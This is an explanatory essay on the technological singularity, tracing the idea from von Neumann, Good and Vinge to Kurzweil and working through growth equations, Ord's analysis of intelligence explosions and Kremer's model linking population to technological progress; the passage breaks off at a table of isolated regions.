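# The technological singularity: can innovation accelerate without more human effort?

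## What futurists mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technology advances so fast, or produces minds so much more capable than people, that human affairs change beyond recognition. In most versions, the change begins when someone builds a machine more intelligent than any human, and that machine takes over the work of inventing. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. By 2026, the heads of large AI companies were publicly using the word to describe the present.

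Every technology so far has required human work. A singularity requires progress that either outpaces this work or doesn't need it. Whether that can happen depends a good deal on which kind of singularity one means.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which the graph of an equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful results, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*. The usual physical example is the centre of a black hole. This mathematical meaning has misled people. Anders Sandberg complains in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that readers assume some quantity must literally become infinite, and so dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. He counts nine meanings of the term in the literature, and almost nobody defends the one that involves infinite progress.

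### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

*John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and colleague, describes the idea in one sentence. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He does not say when they talked, which of them chose the word or what would come afterwards, and he does not mention thinking machines. Just before this, he reports von Neumann's nearly opposite worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science and people might turn their minds to something else entirely.

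The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He defined it as a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", in a passage that Sandberg and many others reprint. He guessed that it would contain a vast artificial neural circuit, but he didn't guess how its successors would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design all of them. "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" he asked.

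Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, named the idea. SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, a collection of dated quotations, includes his recollection of a scientific panel in 1982. There he realized that soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative force would no longer come from people, and the results would be in some sense unknowable to them. In January 1983 he published a short piece on this in the magazine *Omni*, where he described the transition as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

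Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium that NASA sponsored. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent in their own right, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly after. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster than humans do would open a similar gap over them, and it could build a still more intelligent mind in less time than it had taken to build.

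Vinge thought that neither of his predecessors had gone far enough. He took Ulam's sentence to mean that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, the superhuman mind was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would pile up technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Good had made his claim about the last invention conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge found this too comfortable an assumption, because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

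Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to arrive. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, or if machine minds are impossible, he thought computer hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work that each new generation of chips demands. People would have very powerful machines and a golden age of sorts, but progress would end. On this account, human effort cannot keep hardware improving past a certain level of complexity without automation.

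Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, developed the most optimistic version in a series of books that includes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His "law of accelerating returns" treats technology as an evolutionary process in which the methods from one stage help to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He expects people to merge with their machines. *Technological singularity*, an archived reference article, quotes his forecast that "there will be no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". The article also explains that he chose 2045 because he expects computer-based intelligence to far exceed the sum of all human brainpower by then. He expects computers to improve greatly before that date but does not count those advances as the singularity. Unlike Vinge, who places the singularity at the point where such projections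 stop being useful, Kurzweil treats it as a threshold on a curve he believes he can already project.

### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence theorist, sorted these ideas into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

Advocates of accelerating change, the best known of whom is Kurzweil, argue that technological change speeds up further change. On this view, people expect too little when they assume the future will bring roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lives. In the strong form, technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive.

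Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after a superhuman mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable. A person would have to be at least as intelligent as that mind to know what it would do, just as they would have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

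Good and Yudkowsky describe the singularity as an intelligence explosion. Their core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, in which each fission sets off more than one further fission on average. If each improvement in intelligence likewise leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it. Yudkowsky does not require this growth to be smooth.

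The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster contradicts Vinge by predicting what superhuman minds will do, and contradicts the explosion school by assuming that those minds will improve chips at the same pace as human engineers.

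A person can also hold any one of the three views without the other two. For example, someone could consistently believe that technology will change faster and faster for another century while human engineers do all the work, no superhuman mind appears, and good forecasters predict most of the changes.

The limit to prediction can also arise without accelerating progress, as in a model that Sandberg calls linear takeover. Human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If people score 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year, the machines catch up after 18 years. Their progress hasn't accelerated; in percentage terms, it has slowed from 50% a year to 5%. But from then on the machines are more intelligent than people, so Vinge's reason for expecting an unknowable future applies in full.

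An intelligence explosion could begin in one laboratory even if ordinary technology had stagnated for decades. Some things about it might still be predictable, just as someone who cannot foresee any of a strong chess program's moves can still predict that it will win.

These distinctions help in interpreting claims that the singularity has arrived. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description fits accelerating change, rather than Good's intelligence explosion or Vinge's idea of a point beyond which we can't predict the future.

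An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, nearly reversed the usual picture by defining the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. Yudkowsky seems right to object that this definition comes without an argument, since it doesn't explain why that moment should matter. Sandberg nonetheless offers a serious model of such a peak. If the universe holds a finite stock of useful facts, and the remaining ones get harder to find as the stock runs down, knowledge grows exponentially at first and then levels off, with the fastest change in between.

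### Measuring progress against effort

All of these claims are about how fast technology improves, and several are also about who improves it. The example of a bakery can introduce the quantities involved.

Suppose a bakery gets 100 loaves a day out of each oven. That figure can serve as its technology level, an index of what is known or of how efficient a technology is, which economists usually write as A. Two employees spend all their time on new recipes and oven settings. Their work is the research effort, written L. Researchers can be people or machines, and machines count toward L as the number of people whose research they could do.

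After a year of experiments, the ovens yield 110 loaves. The growth rate of the technology level, which is the rate of progress, is 10% a year. If the bakery keeps this up, its doubling time is a little over seven years, so it makes about 200 loaves after seven years and about 400 after fourteen. This is exponential growth, which means the percentage rate stays constant. It can look like acceleration because the yearly gain in loaves keeps getting bigger (10 in the first year, 11 in the second, about 20 by the eighth). Progress accelerates, in the sense that matters for an explosion, only if the percentage goes up and the doubling time shrinks.

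Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the research effort that produced it. If a bakery's two researchers increase its output of loaves by 10% a year, their productivity is 5 percentage points each. Suppose that some years later the easy improvements have all been made, and the bakery needs four researchers to get the same 10%. Productivity has halved to 2.5 points each, but output is still growing exponentially at the same rate. Someone who saw only the output couldn't tell whether a constant team was finding ideas as easily as ever or a growing team was making up for ideas getting harder to find.

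### Three ways to part progress from human effort

The claim that innovation can become independent of human effort has three senses, and evidence for one may have very little bearing on the others.

In the weakest sense, technology grows *faster than effort*, meaning that the technology level rises at a higher percentage rate than research effort does. A bakery whose yield goes up by 10% a year while its research team grows by 3% meets this condition. So does a bakery that always has the same two researchers, as long as it improves at all, because its effort isn't growing. Its progress could slow over a long period from 10% a year to 1% and still meet the condition.

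*Self-sustaining acceleration* requires much more. The growth rate has to keep rising while human effort and every other outside input stay constant. The owner cannot hire more researchers or buy more ovens for them to experiment with. Any speedup from one year to the next has to come from improvements already made.

*Full automation of research* means that no human does any research work. The term does not imply any particular speed of research.

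Either of the last two can happen without the other, though they are easy to confuse because Good's scenario has both: machines do all the designing, and progress speeds up. Two imaginary bakeries show the difference. The owner of the first has replaced both researchers with machines, which test the same number of batches every year and always find a gain of 10 loaves. The second bakery has kept its two researchers, but machines run its test batches in the working ovens. An oven that bakes more loaves also gets through more tests, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the technology level. The machines weigh and measure the test loaves, and each week the researchers taste the best one. They must approve every recipe before it is used, and their hours never change.

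| | First bakery (no human researchers): loaves per oven | Growth rate | Second bakery (two human tasters): loaves per oven | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | | 100 | |
| Year 1 | 110 | 10.0% | 110.0 | 10.0% |
| Year 2 | 120 | 9.1% | 122.1 | 11.0% |
| Year 3 | 130 | 8.3% | 137.0 | 12.2% |
| Year 4 | 140 | 7.7% | 155.8 | 13.7% |

The first bakery has completely automated its research, but its progress slows every year. Progress accelerates at the second bakery, which still needs its people. Its yield would double in 7.3 years at the first year's growth rate and in 5.4 years at the fourth year's rate.

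The second bakery's acceleration depends on generous assumptions: better ovens speed up research in full proportion, new recipes never get harder to find, and one tasting a week is always enough. If the tasters had to try every test loaf, tasting would soon limit the pace of research. Human effort stays constant, but total research effort grows because the machines run more tests each year. The acceleration is still self-sustaining, since the extra machine work comes from the bakery's own improvements rather than from outside.

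Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides Good's scenario according to how much of the work AI has to improve. In a software explosion, better AI software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating, and people could go on designing chips and building the factories that make them. An "AI-technology" explosion also requires AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion requires it to improve chip production as well. Forethought expects AI to take over software work first and chip production last, so a software explosion could begin while people still did much of the work.

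Vinge thought that intelligence amplification, his term for closer teamwork between people and computers, was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building a machine that thinks alone. A singularity reached this way would involve human researchers, at least at the start.

One of the feedback loops in Kurzweil's law, as Sandberg summarizes it, is that people put more resources into developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Some of the acceleration in Kurzweil's curves may therefore come from growing effort, as in the bakery whose owner kept hiring.

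## The mathematics of growth that speeds itself up

The two imaginary bakeries obey the same equation with one number changed. If A is the technology level, in this case the yield of an oven, the equation for how fast it rises is

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the gain in A per unit of time. The constant k sets the general pace and represents all fixed outside inputs, such as a fixed team of human researchers. The growth exponent r measures how strongly today's technology affects the next gain. It is the net effect of better tools speeding up research and easy ideas running out.

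The first bakery has r = 0 because its ovens gain 10 loaves a year whatever their current yield. The second has r = 2 because an oven with twice the yield improves by twice the percentage each year. That doubled percentage applies to twice as many loaves, so the yearly gain is four times as large.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(r−1). If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves, though A never stops rising. If r is exactly 1, A drops out and growth is exponential at the constant rate k. If r is above 1, each gain in A raises the growth rate, which brings the next gain sooner, and A goes to infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity.

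Because k keeps every outside input constant, r above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so that every version begins by growing at 10% a year.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | 9.3 | no finite value |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | 1,024 | |
| 90 | 30.25 | 8,103 | 10 billion | |

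For any r other than 1, these values come from the formula A = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1)), where t is the number of years. When r is above 1, the term in square brackets shrinks to zero after 1/((r − 1)k) years, which is 20 years for r = 1.5 and 100 years for r = 1.1.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the same solution in a slightly different form and was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. Any exponent r above 1 is enough. As r falls towards 1, the date of the singularity moves further into the future but remains finite.

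This makes the equation hard to use on real data. After 20 years, the curve for r = 1 has reached 7.4 and the curve for r = 1.1 has reached 9.3, with the second curve's growth rate up from 10% to 12.5%. Few measurements of technology are accurate enough to tell the two curves apart, even though the first keeps doubling every seven years forever and the second reaches infinity at year 100.

### Why an exponential curve has no special point

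People often mistake plain exponential growth for the approach to a singularity because its graph seems flat for a long time and then bends sharply upwards at a "knee". But the position of the knee depends on where the graph ends. One doubling time before the right-hand edge, the curve is at half its final height. Three doublings before the edge it is at an eighth, and seven doublings before, at less than a hundredth. So the curve looks flat until a few doublings before the edge, wherever the edge is.

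The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who observed that if the same trend is plotted again five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years. Kevin Kelly complained in The Technium, his online book, that the moment when an exponential seems to shoot up to infinity is always "just about now". On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the curve becomes a straight line and the knee disappears.

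Tim Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense* goes further and rejects the word altogether, because no part of an exponential curve differs from any other. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, adds that exponential growth is ordinary, with the examples of a bank account that doubles in about 70 years and an economy that grows 3% a year and doubles in about 23.

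These critics are right about r = 1, but their argument fails when r is above 1. The curve then has a special point, the date on which the formula gives infinity. A logarithmic axis doesn't remove this point, because the line still bends upwards and becomes vertical on the same date.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave an early reason to expect r to be above 1. The simplest version of the argument is a later retelling by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. Human engineers have doubled the speed of computers at regular intervals. Suppose that AI systems running on those computers take over the engineering. Each time they double the speed of computers, they also double their own working speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on.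 The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the times add up to a finite total. With r = 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the one before, but the total is still finite. With r = 1, every doubling takes equally long, and the total has no limit.

Solomonoff's own, more careful model describes a community of computer scientists with a constant number of people and a growing number of machines. A fixed yearly budget buys more machines, and the computing power each dollar buys improves at a rate proportional to the size of the whole community. With only humans, computing costs halve every four years. When the machines match the humans, costs halve every two years, and from then on the community's growth depends more and more closely on the square of its size.

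Solomonoff calculated how long growth would take to reach infinity, starting with the human community alone. It would take 4.62 years if a year's budget could buy machines equal to that community at the starting price, 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget, and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget by 99% delays the singularity by only about 17 years because most of the machines' growth comes from falling costs. Solomonoff didn't believe growth would become infinite, and took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that point. But he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely within the 11 years. His critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling, which he noted had happened only because engineers switched to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

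In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If only people add knowledge, and they do so at a steady pace, computer speed doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law. He then assumed that computers also add knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed.

For a long time, growth looks almost unchanged. Suppose the old doubling time was two years. Computers contribute a seventh as much as people do six years before the singularity, a third as much four years before, and an equal amount two years before. Someone extrapolating from the six-year mark would expect growth only slightly faster than the old doubling every two years, and would be badly wrong within six years.

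Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked out something similar, objected to this reasoning in a message that Hanson (1999) quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec*. He argued that knowledge probably can't keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns will diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people will waste some of their effort. Moravec had partly conceded the point, noting that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and that searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He tried much weaker links between knowledge and computer speed, and most of them still produced a singularity. It disappeared when speed was merely proportional to knowledge, which gives ordinary exponential growth, but returned when speed rose with the square of knowledge.

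Finney's objection is a reason to expect a lower r. Whether r falls below 1 depends on how large the losses are, and neither he nor Moravec had measured them.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Under the power-law equation, growth either ends in a singularity or is no faster than exponential. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this clean division comes from the choice of equation. He lets the speed of growth be any positive function f(A).

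His test for a singularity works by adding up times. Each small step upwards takes a time equal to the height of the step divided by f(A), since a faster climb makes for a shorter step. Adding the times for all the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

The process has a singularity if the total is finite. Otherwise, A eventually passes every level but remains finite at every date.

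Ord's main example is growth proportional to A log A, where log A is roughly the number of digits in A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the doubling times don't shrink fast enough for A to become infinite in a finite time. The hundredth doubling takes about half as long as the fiftieth, and the two-hundredth about half as long as the hundredth. Times that shrink like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ add up to a total that grows without limit. If A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, its number of zeros doubles every year, so A reaches 10,000 in the second year, 100 million in the third and a 1 followed by 16 zeros in the fourth.

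After working this out, Ord discovered that Kurzweil had favoured the same formula in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec. In Kurzweil's argument, which Sandberg reprints, the internet's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Multiplying that by the number of users gives A log A. Although Kurzweil is the writer most closely associated with the singularity, he thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he couldn't see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

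Taken alone, A log A is a narrow case. Moravec had found that squaring the logarithm was enough to bring the singularity back, and Ord admits that even a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could push growth below A log A. He says he would have treated the case as an interesting footnote if he had not also considered how long each round of improvement takes.

### The time that each round takes

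The equations so far assume that every improvement helps with the next one immediately, but real feedback comes in steps. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, and gives the everyday example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the howl rises in steps of that length. People often don't notice steps that short. When an AI company trains a model, uses it to design the next one and then trains that one, each step takes months or years.

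A fixed generation time makes a singularity impossible, as the second bakery shows. If each improvement took effect instantly, r = 2 would give infinitely many loaves after exactly ten years. In the bakery as described, improvements take effect once a year, so the yield is 613 loaves at year 10, 1.6 million at year 15 and 2.6 billion at year 16. The yield becomes implausibly large for a bakery, but it stays finite in every later year because only a finite number of rounds fit before any future date, and each adds a finite amount. This remains true if the feedback is stronger or the rounds are shorter, as long as the rounds have a minimum length.

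Ord therefore lets the generation time shrink from round to round and proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Infinitely many rounds then fit in before some date, and their gains raise A past every level.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. The first multiplies A by 2 to the power A in every round, and its nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time. These times add up to infinity, so the process has no singularity. The second adds only 1/n to A in its nth round, but the round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a unit. These times have a finite sum, and A still grows without limit, so the process has a singularity.

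Ord uses the pair to show how sharp the border is. The pair also suggests that the border might not matter much to anyone living through the process. If both start with A at 1, the process without a singularity reaches a number more than 600 digits long in its fourth round, after about two units of time. The process with a singularity takes nearly nine units to reach 10 and more than 90 further units to reach infinity.

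Ord's theorem also means that a shrinking doubling time isn't evidence of a coming singularity. A's doubling time can fall towards zero while every round takes exactly a year, because each round achieves more. Suppose an AI system's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and always remains finite. Under the power-law equation, the same three months would suggest that r is above 1 and that A will become infinite at a finite time.

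### From a human pace to a machine pace

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI research take decades, such as developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips. Others take months, such as improving the long first stage of a model's training. A system can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools account for a small part of its research ability, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed.

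If generation times fall a long way and then stop falling, he expects roughly four stages. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI does more of the research, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential for a while. When rounds can't get any shorter, the growth rate settles at a much higher level, and growth is exponential again. Finally, A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

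A simple case shows how large the middle step could be. Suppose each round improves A by 10%. If a round takes a year, A grows by 10% a year. If a round takes a month, A more than triples every year. If rounds never got shorter than a month, A's annual growth rate would stay at that level.

This sequence depends on each round improving A by a constant percentage. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter. The ceiling could also be low. Besides the limits of intelligence itself, Ord lists several things that could set it, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, a lack of training data for some skills, and flaws in the AI system that started the process. An intelligence explosion could therefore stall well short of the near-perfect rationality that people sometimes assume it would produce.

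In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI systems improving themselves would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he stressed that this was uncertain. He doesn't find the milder outcomes reassuring. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

In his phases, the growth rate accelerates by itself for a limited time and then stops rising. This doesn't require a singularity or an r that stays above 1 forever. The important question is how far the rounds can shorten, and he suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. A measured r above 1 over a few years is some evidence for an explosion, but the total in his test depends on how f(A) behaves as A keeps rising. Fast growth later can make up for slow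 growth now, and slow growth later can cancel out fast growth now. Near the border between explosion and no explosion, rough measurements of AI ability can't show which will happen.

### When the measure goes to infinity and the ability doesn't

So far A has been a number with an obvious meaning, like loaves per oven. For intelligence, nobody agrees on what to count, and even people who agreed on which of two systems is more intelligent could disagree about what numbers to assign them.

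Chess programs' improvement over time looks linear on the usual Elo scale. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, meaning the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Both descriptions are correct, so whether progress counts as exponential, or as faster than exponential, can depend on which scale a researcher uses.

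According to Ord, the test for a singularity depends less on the choice of measure. If A goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa, so researchers can use either one. The choice matters when one measure can go to infinity but the other has an upper limit.

His example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by 2 percentage points every year. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over five years, while the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25, 50 and then infinity. That sequence fits the power-law equation with r = 2 exactly and has a finite-time singularity, but the only thing that happens on that date is that the system stops making mistakes at one kind of task.

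Perfect reliability may be hard to reach in practice, but it isn't paradoxical. Physicists make a similar distinction between kinds of infinity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole gave an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates, unlike the infinity at the centre.

Ord applies this to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. A system that could do the kinds of tasks in the test perfectly at any length would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or having new ideas. Ord also argues that a system with unlimited computing power might still do badly on tasks where nobody has a clear way to score its answers,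 because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Such a measure could reach infinity without bringing Good's explosion any closer. Ord also doubts that a longer time horizon would shorten generation times much, since the horizon measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

### "Nothing becomes infinite"

Sandberg discusses an argument by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that builds on the objection that nothing real becomes infinite. They require that, in a plausible account, knowledge never becomes infinite at any future date, which rules out r above 1. They also require that knowledge fall to zero only in the infinitely distant past. This rules out r below 1, because knowledge would then have started from zero at some definite date. That leaves r = 1, so they conclude that knowledge grows exponentially.

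Sandberg replies that a model of something as complicated as human knowledge doesn't have to hold for all time. Physicists still use their equations for gravity even though these contain infinities, which mark where the equations stop applying. Similarly, a singularity in a growth equation suggests that something the equation leaves out will take over before the predicted date. The equation only has to fit past and present growth better than the alternatives do.

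This seems clearly right, and it applies to exponential growth too. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and biologists don't reject the exponential model for that reason. Hakenes and Irmen's preferred equation also gives unlimited knowledge, given enough time. Ord points out that a model with a singularity may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of values of A, because A changes so much in that time.

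Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, wrote that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. Densities at the horizon are finite but large enough to make it hard to see past from outside. This justifies the word "singularity" but leaves open whether any growth equation with r above 1 describes technology.

Anyone who replies that the equation need only fit for a while gives up the singularity's date as a forecast and still doesn't know how long the fit will last. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, observes that in natural systems, friction and limits typically bend such growth into an S-shape long before the singularity, and that nobody knows where those limits lie for AI systems that do AI research. An S-curve that levels off at three times the starting point and one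 that levels off at a million times can look the same at the beginning. The best-known hyperbola in real data fit the growth of the world's population well for centuries, then stopped fitting around 1970.

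## Population as the human input in long-run acceleration

In 1960 three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, put a date on the end of that hyperbola. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that a very simple formula fits them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)^0.99

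The "years left" are counted to late 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is almost inversely proportional to the time remaining, and roughly doubles whenever that time halves. The formula gives 179 billion people one year before the end and an infinite number on the last day, which the three engineers placed on Friday 13 November 2026.

The curve typically missed the population estimates by about 7%, and the paper estimated that the predicted date was accurate to within five and a half years. By its calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper briefly explained that animals that cannot communicate compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, while people can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow faster per head. It offered no theory of technology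 to support this explanation.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | just under 8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

The figure for 2000 is close to the "6 billion today" of the economic historian DeLong (1998). The world's population reached 8 billion only in November 2022, according to the United Nations count in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.30 billion for 1 July, based on UN projections, and growth of 0.83% a year. At that rate the population reaches 8.33 billion on 13 November, which is the figure in the last row.

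For more than thirty years, the formula underestimated world population. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that it began to fall behind around 1993. Growth had slowed relative to the formula much earlier. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, when the formula required only 1.6%. In the 1970s the two rates were about equal, and in the 1980s population grew by 1.8% a year, when the formula required 2.4%. Because of the lead from the 1960s, the change did not show in the population total for about two decades.

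### Why more people could mean faster growth

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offers a theory of why larger populations produce faster technological progress. It starts from what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. A bakery that opens a second shop needs a second oven, but it can use the same recipe. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people gets twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer takes this view from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon.

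His simplest model has two parts. The first is Thomas Malthus's assumption that population rises until people are back at a fixed standard of living. Let p be population and A the technology level. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A × p^α

where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is then A × p^(α−1). If this always returns to the same level, population must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer takes one-third as a generous estimate of land's share of output, 1 − α, which makes population proportional to the cube of A. Technology that is 10% better then supports 33% more people.

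The second part is about inventors:

growth rate of A = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Because population follows the cube of technology, its percentage growth rate is three times that of technology:

growth rate of p = 3g × p, or dp/dt = 3g × p²

This is the second bakery's equation, with people in place of loaves. Its solution is population = 1 ÷ (3g × years left), which is the engineers' hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1.

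Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates that go back a million years, to the toolmaking *Homo erectus*. Over 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the model predicts. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. He also estimated the power of population to which its growth rate is proportional. The model predicts a power of 1, and his estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960.

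The fit is loose in places. Kremer's series shows population falling slightly between 1200 and 1400, the time of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and not growing between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty collapsed. More awkwardly, population grew by nearly 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, faster than at any time in the following 1,200 years, although the later population was several times larger.

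Kremer's model applies to everyone who shares a pool of ideas. This is his answer to the objection that China and India were poor and very populous for a long time without leading the world in invention. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology from all over the world, and its own small number of inventors hardly matters. Kremer also considers whether poverty makes people less inventive. If it does, and crowding lowers incomes, a sudden increase in population could slow invention, but only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. In his model this effect disappears over the long run, because population grows in response to better technology and income stays level.

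### Regions that the sea cut off

If progress depends on how many people can share ideas, then populations without contact should progress at different speeds. The end of the last ice age provided a test, because melting ice raised the sea around 10,000 BC and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Almost no technology passed between them for more than 11,000 years. Larger regions had room for more people at the start, so in Kremer's model they should have progressed faster.

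| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

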